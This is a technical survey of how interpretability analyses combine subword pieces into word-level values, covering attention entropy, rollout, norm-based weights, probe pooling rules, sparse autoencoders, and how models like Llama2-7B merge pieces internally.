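Adding entropies over a word's pieces creates a stronger bias. In *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested whether people read more slowly where GPT-2's attention is more spread out. For each head, they divided the entropy of each piece's attention to earlier pieces by its maximum, so it ranged from 0 to 1. They then added the values of a split word's pieces. A three-piece word with a value of 0.8 at each piece has a total of 2.4, while an unsplit word cannot exceed 1.

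One study summed both normalized attention entropy and surprisal over the pieces of each word. Summing is correct for surprisal, because the negative log probabilities of the pieces add up to that of the word, but no such identity holds for normalized entropies. On a set of stories that 181 people read word by word, an increase of one standard deviation in the entropy measure predicted 6.87 milliseconds more reading time, compared with 2.56 for surprisal. The regression controlled for word length and frequency but not for the number of pieces, so it is unclear how much of the 6.87 milliseconds reflects the spread of attention rather than the number of pieces.

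The same problem affects Oh and Schuler's measure of how much attention changes from one piece to the next, which they also summed over pieces. It correlated at about 0.90 with the entropy measure, and summing both over the same pieces would tend to raise the correlation. The change measure averaged 19.0 for nouns at the end of a subject and 16.5 for other nouns in the stories. They suggest that the difference reflects the effort of moving from subject to predicate. But if each piece contributes about 16, an average difference of 0.16 pieces per noun would produce the same gap.

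### Rollout across layers

A weight in a later layer refers to a vector that already contains information from other positions. Attention rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema from 2020, estimates how much each input piece contributes by multiplying the matrices of successive layers. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, give the formula

$$\tilde A_\ell = \hat A_\ell \tilde A_{\ell-1}, \qquad \hat A_\ell = \tfrac12 \bar A_\ell + \tfrac12 I,$$

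where $\bar A_\ell$ is the average attention matrix of layer $\ell$. For the first layer, $\tilde A_1 = \hat A_1$. The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which carries each piece's own vector forward to the next layer.

The analyst can convert the final product to words or convert every layer before multiplying. Leave out the residual connection for now, and let $M$ average the rows of a word's pieces and $S$ sum their columns, as in the sum-mean rule. For two layers, the results differ by

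$$M A_2 A_1 S - (M A_2 S)(M A_1 S) = M A_2 (I - SM) A_1 S.$$

The product $SM$ replaces each piece's row with the average row of its word. If all the pieces of a word distribute their attention over words in the same way in layer 1, this replacement changes nothing and the two results agree.

Suppose that in layer 1 "token" puts all its weight on "the" and "##izer" puts all its weight on "works". In layer 2, "works" puts all its weight on "##izer". Multiplying the subword attention matrices before converting to words traces "works" back through "##izer" to "works", so "the" contributes nothing. Converting each matrix to words first gives "works" a weight of 1 on "tokenizer", and "tokenizer" a weight of 0.50 on each of the other two words. The product then gives "the" a contribution of 0.50 to "works", even though the model has no path between them.

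This is an instance of a known problem with Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Since each row sums to 1, we can read rollout as a random walk that starts at a piece in the top layer and moves down one layer at a time. If we convert each layer to word level first, we lose track of which piece of a word the walk has reached and pick one at random for the next step. A Markov chain is lumpable if this makes no difference, which requires all the states in a group to have the same total probability of moving to each group. The textbook definition uses the same matrix at every step, but in a Transformer the matrix changes between layers, so the condition has to hold in every layer except the top one, where the walk takes its first step.

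The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the results also agree if the later layer divides its attention evenly among the pieces of each attended word. If we use the earlier matrix for "the tokenizer works" in both layers, the row for "works" is the same whether we multiply or convert first, because "works" puts 0.22 on each piece of "tokenizer". The attention from "tokenizer" to "the" is 0.1870 if we multiply first but 0.1845 if we convert first.

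The residual connection makes the difference smaller. It keeps every piece within its own word, so the identity matrix satisfies the condition exactly. With half the weight on the identity in each layer, the difference for two layers falls to a quarter, or from 0.50 to 0.125 in the extreme example. Multiplying first is still better, since it takes little compute and keeps information from the model.

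Attention flow needs a different approach because adding the flows to a word's pieces can overstate the flow to the whole word. If two pieces can each receive a flow of 0.3 when calculated separately, but both flows must pass through the same connection with a capacity of 0.3, the word can receive only 0.3 in total. The sum over pieces is an upper limit on the flow to the word, and the maximum, which Brandl and colleagues use, is a lower limit. To get the exact value, the analyst must join the pieces into a single endpoint before calculating the flow.

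### Weights multiplied by vector norms

Norm-based methods take account of the size of the vectors, which plain attention weights leave out, by measuring the length, or norm, of each weighted vector. Let $f(x_j)$ be the vector that a head would add to the output if it put all its weight on piece $j$. The contribution of piece $j$ to piece $i$ is then $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. For a split word, the analyst can add the norms of the pieces or add the vectors and then take the norm. By the triangle inequality,

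$$\Big\| \sum_{j \in v} \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \Big\| \le \sum_{j \in v} \| \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \|.$$

The sum of the norms equals the norm of the sum only if all the nonzero vectors point in the same direction. Suppose that "token" contributes the vector (0.3, 0.4) and "##izer" contributes (0.3, −0.4). Each has a norm of 0.5, so the norms sum to 1.0, but the vectors add up to (0.6, 0), which has a norm of 0.6. If "the" contributes a vector of norm 0.8, "tokenizer" ranks above it when the norms are summed and below it when the vectors are summed first.

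The parts of 0.4 and −0.4 cancel before they reach the output, so the norm of the summed vectors is the better measure of the word's net effect. It is also less biased by the number of pieces. For $k$ vectors of equal length, the sum of the norms is always $k$ times the length of one vector, but the norm of the summed vectors is only $\sqrt{k}$ times that length if the vectors are at right angles. Two large contributions can cancel, so a small net effect does not mean that the head ignored the word.

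This reasoning applies only to the attended word. The head's outputs at "token" and "##izer" go to different positions, and the head does not add them together, so averaging the two vectors before taking the norm would show a cancellation that never happens in the head. The analyst should therefore take the norm for each attending piece and then average the norms.

Using norm-based weights instead of plain attention weights can change the results considerably. Modarressi and colleagues compared rollout with gradient-based saliency, which measures how sensitive the model's answer is to each input piece. In a BERT model trained to classify sentiment, the average Spearman correlation between the two was −0.11 when rollout used plain weights and 0.44 when it used norms. Including the actual residual vectors raised it to 0.73. Oh and Schuler found that norm-based weights generally predicted reading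 times better than plain weights.

Combining norms with rollout requires a compromise, because accounting for cancellation between a word's pieces means merging columns in every layer, but rollout is more accurate if the analyst converts to words only at the end. For a single layer, the analyst can add the vectors of a word's pieces before taking the norm. For rollout, it is simpler to keep the norms of individual pieces, rescale each row to sum to 1, multiply the layers and then convert to words. The resulting totals will overstate the contribution of split words whose pieces have vectors that partly cancel.

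## Reducing several piece activations to one word value

Adding attention weights makes sense because the weights in a row are shares of a total. Hidden states and neuron activations have no such total, so the right way to combine them depends on what the analyst wants to know.

### Formulas for eight pooling rules

Let $u_1, \dots, u_k$ be the hidden states of a word's $k$ pieces at one layer. Ács and colleagues tested nine ways to pool them. The table lists all of these except concatenating the last two vectors.

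| rule | word vector | trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| first | $u_1$ | none |
| last | $u_k$ | none |
| mean | $\frac{1}{k} \sum_j u_j$ | none |
| sum | $\sum_j u_j$ | none |
| maximum | $\max_j u_{jd}$ for each coordinate $d$ | none |
| mix of first and last | $w u_1 + (1-w) u_k$ | $w$ |
| learned attention | $\sum_j a_j u_j$, with $a_j = e^{\alpha_j} / \sum_l e^{\alpha_l}$ | those that compute $\alpha_j$ |
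| recurrent network | $[\overrightarrow{s}_k ; \overleftarrow{s}_1]$ | the whole network |

Learned attention gives each piece a score $\alpha_j$, which a softmax turns into a weight. The analyst trains it together with the probe, separately from the model's own attention heads. Ács and colleagues compute the scores with a small network. *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (Agarwal, Fincke and colleagues, 2023) uses a single learned vector $v$ and sets $\alpha_j = v \cdot u_j$. Equal scores give the mean, and one score far above the rest gives almost exactly that piece's vector.

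The recurrent network is an LSTM, which updates a state vector $s$ after reading each piece. One copy reads the pieces from left to right and another from right to left, and the word vector consists of their final states joined together. Ács and colleagues use a version that reduces 768 numbers per piece to 100 per word.

Agarwal and colleagues also weight pieces by rarity. Each piece gets the score $\log(N/n_t)$, where $N$ is the number of words in a corpus and $n_t$ is the number that contain the piece, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, the weights are proportional to $1/n_t$ when the logarithm is natural. A piece found in 10 words would get a thousand times the weight of one found in 10,000, so the rarest piece in a word often gets nearly all the weight.

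Every rule in the table except the LSTM leaves an unsplit word's vector unchanged. The LSTM transforms unsplit words too, so if it improves a probe's score, the gain may not come from better handling of split words.

### Effects of the number of pieces

The sum of a word's piece activations is $k$ times their mean, where $k$ is the number of pieces, so its length depends on $k$. If the hidden states at a layer have a nonzero average $m$, the sums for words of $k$ pieces average $km$, and a linear probe can estimate $k$ from a sum's projection onto $m$. Rescaling all vectors to length 1 makes the sum and the mean identical, because they point in the same direction.

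Since tokenizers split names much more often than words like "the", a probe could learn something about parts of speech from the number of pieces alone.

The mean and the maximum also depend on $k$. In the simplest case, each of a vector's 768 coordinates is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1:

| pieces | variance of the mean | expected maximum | typical length, mean vector | typical length, sum vector |
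|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 16.0 | 48.0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.03 | 13.9 | 55.4 |

The mean of $k$ independent values, each with variance 1, has variance $1/k$, because their sum has variance $k$ and dividing the sum by $k$ divides its variance by $k^2$. Real pieces of a word are not independent. If each pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean is $(1 + (k-1)\rho)/k$, so with a correlation of 0.5, four pieces give 0.625 instead of 0.25. The mean vector still shrinks as the number of pieces grows, which pulls a linear probe's scores towards its constant term and tends to make the probe less confident about split words.

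Taking the maximum raises every coordinate, so the average of the 768 coordinates is about 0 for an unsplit word and 0.56 for a word of two pieces, with a standard deviation of less than 0.04 in both cases. A linear probe that weighted all coordinates equally could separate the two kinds of word almost perfectly. Real hidden states would show a weaker pattern, but the maximum doesn't remove information about the piece count.

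The maximum of hidden states also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two pieces have the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), whose coordinatewise maximum is (2, 2). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, take the maximum and rotate back, the result is (0, 2). Neither result is more correct, because hidden states have no preferred axes. The maximum is easier to justify for neuron activations, which do have them.

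### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe computes a score $p \cdot u + b$ from a vector $u$, with learned weights $p$ and a constant $b$. Its score on the mean vector equals the mean of its scores on the pieces:

$$p \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_j u_j\Big) + b = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j (p \cdot u_j + b).$$

An analyst who trains a linear probe on mean vectors can therefore apply it to each piece to see how much that piece contributed to the word's score. The equation holds for scores but not for probabilities. If a yes-or-no probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.9 at one piece and 0.2 at the other, it gives 0.6 for the mean vector rather than the average probability of 0.55, because averaging the vectors averages the log-odds.

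With maximum pooling, scoring the pooled vector can give a different result from pooling the piece scores. A linear probe with weights of (−1, −1) and no constant gives both (2, 0) and (0, 2) a score of −2, but it gives their elementwise maximum, (2, 2), a score of −4. A nonlinear probe can produce the same mismatch even with mean pooling. For example, if a probe replaces negative scores with 0, piece scores of 3 and −3 become 3 and 0, which average 1.5, but the mean vector's score is 0.

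One well-known probe is linear up to its last step. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, look for a matrix $B$ such that the squared distance between two transformed word vectors matches the number of links between the words in the parse. They average the hidden states of a split word's pieces. If $\bar u$ is that average and $v$ is the vector of another word, then

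$$\|B(\bar u - v)\|^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j \|B(u_j - v)\|^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j \|B(u_j - \bar u)\|^2 .$$

The last term measures how far apart the word's pieces are. Suppose the transformed pieces lie at 1 and 3 on a line and the other word lies at 0. The squared distances are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5, but the average of the pieces lies at 2, and its squared distance is 4. Averaging therefore makes split words seem closer to the rest of the sentence than their pieces are on average. Training can partly compensate because $B$ is fitted to averaged vectors, but a single matrix cannot apply a different correction to each word.

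Hewitt and Manning call their result a lower bound on BERT's performance, presumably because another pooling rule might do better. They compared BERT with ELMo, an older model that builds one vector per word from the word's characters and so needs no pooling. BERT-base still recovered 79.8% of the links in the parse, against 77.0% for ELMo, so averaging does not explain BERT's lead.

### A feature that is active on one piece

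The differences are easiest to see with a single number per piece. The table shows four possible patterns for a word of three pieces.

| activations | first | last | mean | maximum | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

An analyst who counts any activation above 3 as active would miss the first pattern if they used the first piece or the mean. The mean and the sum cannot distinguish a strong activation on one piece from weak activations on all three. Learned attention would give a value between the lowest and highest activations. For example, attention scores of 0, 0 and 2 give the last piece a weight of 0.79, which produces a value of 4.7 for the first pattern.

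The maximum is the natural way to check whether a neuron is active anywhere in a word, but it gives split words more chances to count as active. If a neuron is active on a random 5% of pieces, it is active on 5% of unsplit words and on $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14%, of three-piece words. A neuron may therefore seem to prefer names only because names have more pieces. The maximum also hides large negative activations in models whose neurons can have them.

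The same choices arise with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that convert a hidden state into a much longer list of feature values, most of them 0, and then reconstruct the hidden state from that list. Researchers use them hoping that each feature will have a clearer meaning than a single neuron.

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) applied an autoencoder with 131,072 features to Llama 3 8B and represented each word in an English treebank by the feature activations of its first piece. They argue that the word's identity first becomes available at that piece, and that averaging in later pieces might dilute the relevant activations.

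The argument about identity does not work for split words. Llama is a causal model, so the hidden state at the first piece cannot reflect an ending that marks the word as a noun or an adverb. The dilution argument is better, but it doesn't apply to all of their measurements. For each part of speech, they count how many features are needed so that at least one is active on 95% of its words. Any value above 0 counts as active, so a mean of 2 counts the same as a value of 6.

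They found that open classes such as nouns need more features than closed classes such as determiners, and attributed this mainly to the greater variety of word forms in open classes. The pooling rule may also have contributed, because tokenizers mostly split open-class words, and the first piece of a split word can be a fragment with little grammatical information. Counting only unsplit words would show how much of the difference remains.

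The same arithmetic applies in other recent studies that pool sparse features over longer stretches of text. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) averages features over each sentence to predict brain activity. Two of the features that often helped prediction are active on the first piece of a sentence, so averaging turned them into measures of sentence length. An activation of 6 on the first piece becomes 0.6 in a sentence of ten pieces and 0.3 in a sentence of twenty. Similarly, averaging over a word's pieces would turn a feature that is active only on the last piece into a measure of how many pieces the word has.

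*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) keeps the $N$ strongest features of each piece and then sums them over the text. This can discard a feature that is moderately active everywhere. Suppose $N$ is 1 and a text has three pieces. One feature has a value of 2 on all three pieces, but on each piece a different feature has a value of 3. The first feature would have the highest total, 6, but it is dropped before the sum.

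Another option is to pool the hidden states first and encode the result. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trains an autoencoder on the mean hidden state of a passage, so that its features describe the passage as a whole. If a feature's encoder scores on three pieces are −6, −6 and 6, an encoder that replaces negative scores with 0 gives activations of 0, 0 and 6, with a mean of 2. Averaging the hidden states first gives a score of −2 and an activation of 0. With this type of encoder, averaging the hidden states first never gives a higher value than averaging the activations. An autoencoder trained on single pieces may also work poorly on averages, because its training data didn't include them. *Beyond Token Scale* avoids this problem by training on averages.

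### Conventions and the reasons for them

Many researchers use the first piece because BERT's developers did. When Devlin and colleagues tested BERT on finding names in text, they passed the first piece's vector to the classifier and gave no reason for the choice. In their main experiments, they trained BERT together with the classifier, so the model could learn to collect the information the task needed at the first piece. Training a probe doesn't change the model, so this precedent is weaker support for using the first piece in probing than in building a name tagger.

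According to Agarwal and colleagues, the first piece is also the usual choice in Hugging Face's benchmarks for labelling words. They explain that it often suits English words such as "attacked", which XLM-RoBERTa splits into "attack" and "ed", because the first piece has most of the meaning. In the Arabic word for "and he attacked", however, the first piece means "and" and the verb comes last.

In *Multilingual Constituency Parsing with Self-Attention and Pre-Training*, Kitaev, Cao and Klein (2018) kept each word's last-piece vector for a parser that divides sentences into nested phrases. They briefly tried the first piece instead and saw no substantial effect on English. They too trained BERT along with the parser, which passed the word vectors through two more attention layers. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* also takes activations at the last piece, because it studies how causal models build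 a representation of the whole word there.

*Named Entity Recognition and Relation Extraction using Enhanced Table Filling* (2020) uses the maximum because it did better on development data than the first piece, the mean, or a mean that included BERT's special opening piece. This is sensible for building a tagger, but it makes the pooling rule depend on the labels, which matters if the aim is to study the model.

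*What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia et al., 2019) uses learned attention because its probe has to handle spans of any length. A span could be a phrase such as "strawberry ice cream" or a single word such as "pineapples", which one tokenizer splits into "pinea" and "pples". The probe reduces each piece's vector to 256 numbers, then computes a score for each piece and uses the scores to take a weighted sum of the reduced vectors. It receives only the vectors inside the span, so any information about the rest of the sentence must come from the model.

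### Learned pooling as part of the probe

A learned pooling rule is trained on the same labels as the classifier, so it is part of the probe rather than the model. Ács and colleagues kept their classifier small, at about 40,000 parameters, so that it would rely on the hidden states instead of memorizing the data. Learned attention raised the number to 77,000, and the LSTM to 330,000. A higher score with the LSTM could mean that the hidden states contain information that simpler rules miss, or that the larger probe learned more of the task by itself.

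An artificial task shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has not combined any pieces, so each vector depends only on its own piece. The label is 1 for "low" + "er" and "new" + "est", and 0 for "low" + "est" and "new" + "er", so no single piece determines it. For a linear probe on the mean to classify the label-1 words correctly, its scores for "low" and "er" must have a positive sum, and so must its scores for "new" and "est", which makes the sum of all four positive. Classifying the label-0 words correctly requires the same sum to be negative, so the probe cannot learn the task.

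A linear probe with learned attention fails for the same reason, because its decision depends on the sign of $\sum_j e^{\alpha_j}(p \cdot u_j + b)$, which is still a sum of one number per piece. An LSTM can learn the task, and so can a classifier with a hidden layer applied to the mean, but their success would show only that the hidden states identify the pieces. A linear probe on a fixed pooling rule is a safer test of whether the model itself has combined the pieces, though it may miss information the model stores nonlinearly.

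Learned attention weights show which piece was most useful for predicting a particular label, so they also aren't a direct description of the model. In the morphology tests by Ács and colleagues, the last piece had the highest weight for more than 80% of words, but for Arabic case, the first piece had the highest weight for 60% of words.

### Controls for learned pooling

One useful control is to train the same pooling rule and classifier on the model's input embeddings, which contain no context. In the artificial task, an LSTM would do as well on the embeddings as on the hidden states, which would show that the probe had combined the pieces itself. Tenney and colleagues used this control to measure how much a probe can learn from the pieces alone. They also tested a version of ELMo with random weights above its word layer, to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

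Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random label and trained the probe to predict it. Since the labels have no linguistic content, the probe has to memorize them. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the random one is its selectivity. These are their results for parts of speech with ELMo:

| probe | real labels (%) | random labels (%) | selectivity |
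|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was much better at memorizing. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help. ELMo has one vector per word, so these figures come from classifiers without pooling. To test a pooling rule, the analyst would have to train it on the random labels along with the classifier and report results for split words separately.

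A probe cannot memorize the random label of a word that is missing from its training data. Split words tend to be rare, so more of them will be missing, which lowers accuracy on the random labels and makes the probe look more selective. Comparing only words that occur in the training data avoids this.

A low selectivity score is a reason for further tests, such as the embedding baseline, but it doesn't prove that a probe is unsuitable. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the model instead of training a classifier on its vectors. Its accuracy was 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it seem the least selective probe, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that high accuracy on random labels must come from the probe, since the model's representations may contribute too.

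Neither control isolates the number of pieces. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem, where a probe could use a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves any link between position and label but removes everything else. For pooling, the analyst could shuffle labels among words with the same number of pieces. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can only predict labels from the piece count, so any improvement the real probe shows over it must come from something else.

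## How models combine the pieces of a word internally

Pooling rules combine a word's pieces outside the model, but the model also combines them internally as it processes text, which researchers call detokenization. It has to do this because the pieces often have little to do with the word's meaning. Llama 2's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". An analyst who represents a word by its last piece assumes that detokenization has finished by the layer under study.

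Most of the detailed evidence comes from Llama2-7B, a causal model with 32 layers numbered from 0, so layer 1 is the second layer.

### Two steps at the last piece

Suppose a tokenizer splits "poor" into "po" and "or". A causal model can only combine the two pieces at "or". The hidden state there starts as the embedding of "or", which is the same whether the word is "poor" or "error". In an early layer, an attention head at "or" attends to "po" and adds the weighted value vector of "po" to the hidden state. That layer's feed-forward block then receives information about both pieces.

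If $e$ is the hidden state at "or" before the layer and $a$ is what the attention heads add, the state after the layer is

$$h = e + a + F(e + a),$$

where $F$ stands for the feed-forward block, including the rescaling of its input. The sum $e + a$ only puts a contribution from "po" next to one from "or". Because $F$ is nonlinear, it can respond to the combination and add something that neither piece would produce alone. Later layers repeat both steps.

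### When the whole word becomes readable

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the hidden states of Llama2-7B distinguish words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words with two to four pieces each and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. Their probe labelled each hidden state according to the four most similar ones in its training data. On the last piece, accuracy was near chance in the first layers and peaked at 89% in layer 13. On the second-to-last piece of words with three or more pieces, accuracy reached only 61%.

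They conclude that the probe detects complete words and not just pieces that often occur together. Completeness does seem to matter, although the last piece also comes after more pieces, which gives the model more evidence that a sequence is odd. Since 53% of the words had only two pieces, even a probe that was right about every longer word would have needed about 79% accuracy on the two-piece words to reach 89% overall, assuming that the nonwords had the same mix of lengths. The probe did much worse on the second-to-last piece of three-piece words, which also has just one piece of the word before it.

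In a second experiment, Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the last piece's hidden state identifies the whole word. They inserted this vector into a new prompt in place of an ordinary input embedding and had the model repeat the "word" at that position. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced all the pieces of the original word in 64% of cases, although it had never been trained on such vectors as input. For 22.6% of the words, the model couldn't reproduce the word from any layer's vector. It may still have merged some of these words, because the test also requires it to read a vector from a middle layer as if it were an input embedding.

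Words that the vocabulary contains whole allow a more direct test, since each has its own embedding. The researchers split such words artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the last piece's hidden state was closer to the whole word's embedding than to any other. This was true for more than 80% of words at layer 15, and for 93.2% in at least one layer. When a typo caused the split, the match rate peaked at about 40%. The match rate fell in later layers, possibly because the hidden state increasingly represents the model's prediction of the next piece.

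Attention between a word's pieces changes as the model combines them. Kaplan and colleagues measured attention from the last piece to the first in 5,571 two-piece words and compared it with attention from unsplit words to the token before them. Attention was higher for the split words in layers 1 and 2 and lower in layers 3 to 17. After its early peak, attention to the first piece fell by up to about 90%. There was no consistent pattern from layer 18 on.

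### Erasure of the separate pieces

A word's individual pieces become harder to recover from the hidden state as the whole word becomes readable. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict the current piece and its neighbours from a single hidden state. At the last piece of split words and of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding pieces dropped sharply in the early layers of Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They found no comparable drop at other positions.

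They turned this into a score for any sequence of pieces, which is high if the model seems to treat the sequence as a unit. Let $\delta(t, i)$ be the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ gives to the correct piece at position $t + i$. For a sequence of $n$ pieces from position $p$ to position $q$, the score is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{1 + 2n} \Big( \delta(q, 0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q} \sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s(t, i)\, \delta(t, i) \Big),$$

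where $s(t, i)$ is 1 if position $t + i$ lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies before it. Erasing pieces within the sequence therefore raises the score, and erasing pieces before it lowers the score. Suppose that at "er" in "lower" the probability of "er" itself drops by 0.8 and that of "low" by 0.7, while the three drops for pieces before the word are 0.1 each. The score is then (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3)/5, or 0.24.

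The score detects individual words poorly. Feucht and colleagues used it to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into units and kept the multi-piece units that occurred more than once. For Llama2-7B, 44.9% of these were split words or names, but they covered less than 2% of the split words in the articles. For Llama3-8B, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only 5% were split words or names. Many of the other units were longer phrases such as "gold medalists".

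"Erasure" is also a slightly misleading name. In the repetition experiment, Llama2-7B generated all the pieces of a word from the last piece's vector alone, so that vector must still determine the pieces, even though a linear probe can no longer find a separate trace of each one. If a probe can't recover "low" from the hidden state at "er" in layer 9, that hidden state may still encode the first half of the word.

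Merging can also begin before the last piece. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used a similar repetition test on parts of words. For example, the tokenizer of their main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model could repeat "Lay" from the hidden state at "ay" in the first layer, and the full name from the state at "la" in the fifth. They found that the beginnings of words merge gradually like this in several languages.

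The earlier pieces of a word may represent a shorter word with a different meaning, and this affects pooling. If a tokenizer splits "caterpillar" after "cat", averaging the pieces may mix a representation of "cat" into the vector for "caterpillar".

### Exchanging activations between words

Probes and repetition tests show when a word becomes readable, but not which parts of the model are responsible. Busigin and Pinter, in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this with activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. They worked with words that the vocabulary contains whole, so that they could compare each artificially split word with its unsplit form. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two hidden states at layer 30:

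$$\text{canonicity} = \frac{h_{\text{split}} \cdot h_{\text{whole}}}{\|h_{\text{split}}\| \, \|h_{\text{whole}}\|},$$

where $h_{\text{split}}$ is the state at the last piece of the split word. Canonicity also predicts behavior. Among the fifth of split words with the highest values, the most likely next piece was the same as for the unsplit word in 78% of cases, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

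They then paired words that merge well with words that merge badly. Some pairs share their last piece, such as the earlier "po" + "or" (0.91) and "err" + "or" (0.48), so any difference between the two runs must come through attention. Other pairs share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). In these pairs, attention brings nearly the same information to the last piece in both runs, so the difference must come from how the model combines that information with the last piece.

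For pairs with the same last piece, copying layer 1's attention output from the successful word closed 53% of the gap. (The 50.8% given earlier comes from a variant of the measure that also works for two-word sequences.) The model's most likely next piece matched that of the successful word's unsplit form in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. Copying the same activation from an unrelated word raised this only to 3.9%.

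For pairs with the same first piece, the same intervention closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output of layer 1 closed 53%. Together, these results are strong evidence that attention supplies information about the earlier piece and the feed-forward block then determines the effect of that information.

Three of the 32 attention heads in layer 1 account for most of the effect. Copying the outputs of all three together closed 39% of the gap, more than the 24% obtained by adding the effect of one head alone (17%) to that of the other two together (7%). Almost all of this effect came through the value vectors of the first piece. Exchanging the queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing.

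The attention weights still matter, because a head at "or" that put no weight on "po" could not pass the value vector of "po" to "or". The result shows only that the weights are similar enough in the two runs to be interchangeable. The inputs consisted of just a start marker and the two pieces, so the heads had little else to attend to, whereas in a full sentence they have to select the right piece from many.

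In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) show how this selection can work. They broke the attention scores in the first layer of GPT-2 into terms that depend on the pieces, on their positions, or on both. Apart from a scaling factor, one term depends on the embeddings of the two pieces and not on their positions, so they could calculate it from the model's weights without running the model. In two of the heads, the earlier piece with the highest value for "iens" was "sap", as in "sapiens". In the best head, this term separated pieces that belong together from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

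The same head links surnames to first names, such as "Jackson" to "Michael", so it does more than merge the pieces of a single word. In such a head, a strong weight between two neighbouring words may reflect the merging of a name rather than a syntactic relation.

### Stored words or composed words

Kaplan and colleagues agree with Busigin and Pinter on the order of the two steps but not on what the feed-forward block does. According to Kaplan and colleagues, the block retrieves a representation of the word from an inner lexicon stored in its weights, while Busigin and Pinter argue that it computes the representation by a continuous transformation of its input.

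Some of the evidence for retrieval comes from the outputs that feed-forward blocks add to the hidden state. For 70% of words with typos, the embedding closest to a block's output was the correct word's in at least one layer, usually a few layers before the hidden state itself matched. The researchers also split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the feed-forward outputs that matched the full word, which affected about 5% of layers. The hidden state then matched the full word in 18% of cases, compared with 85% without the deletion. Deleting the same number of random outputs had little or no effect.

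This experiment is partly circular, because the same comparison with the word's embedding is used both to choose which outputs to delete and to measure the damage. A test with capital cities avoids the problem. Llama2-7B named the capital correctly for 95% of countries when the country's name was whole and 88% when the name was split in two. Deleting random feed-forward outputs lowered accuracy on the split names to 74%, and deleting those that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The feed-forward outputs clearly matter, but they would also matter if the model composed the word from its pieces.

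The main argument for composition comes from scaling the feed-forward output of layer 1. When Busigin and Pinter multiplied it by a factor rising from 0 to 1, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that a discrete lookup would have produced a step or threshold. But they scaled the output after the block had computed it, and adding a gradually larger vector would normally have a gradual effect even if the block had retrieved that vector from a store. A more informative test would change the block's input gradually, from the attention output for "err" to the one for "po", and check whether the block's output switches abruptly.

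The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors and can store a word in more than one layer, which is close to composition. Newly coined words with familiar parts might distinguish the two accounts, since a stored lexicon has no entry for them. For analysts, the difference matters mainly for rare words. If the model retrieves words from a stored lexicon, merging should fail for words missing from it, whereas composition could work to some degree for any word.

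### Position encoding and merging depth

Merging takes more layers in some models than in others. Busigin and Pinter tested twelve causal models by copying the whole hidden state at the last piece, one layer at a time, between paired inputs that differ only in the first piece. The table shows eight of these models, with the first layer at which copying closed at least 80% of the gap.

| model | position encoding | layers | two pieces | three pieces | four pieces |
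|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama2-7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
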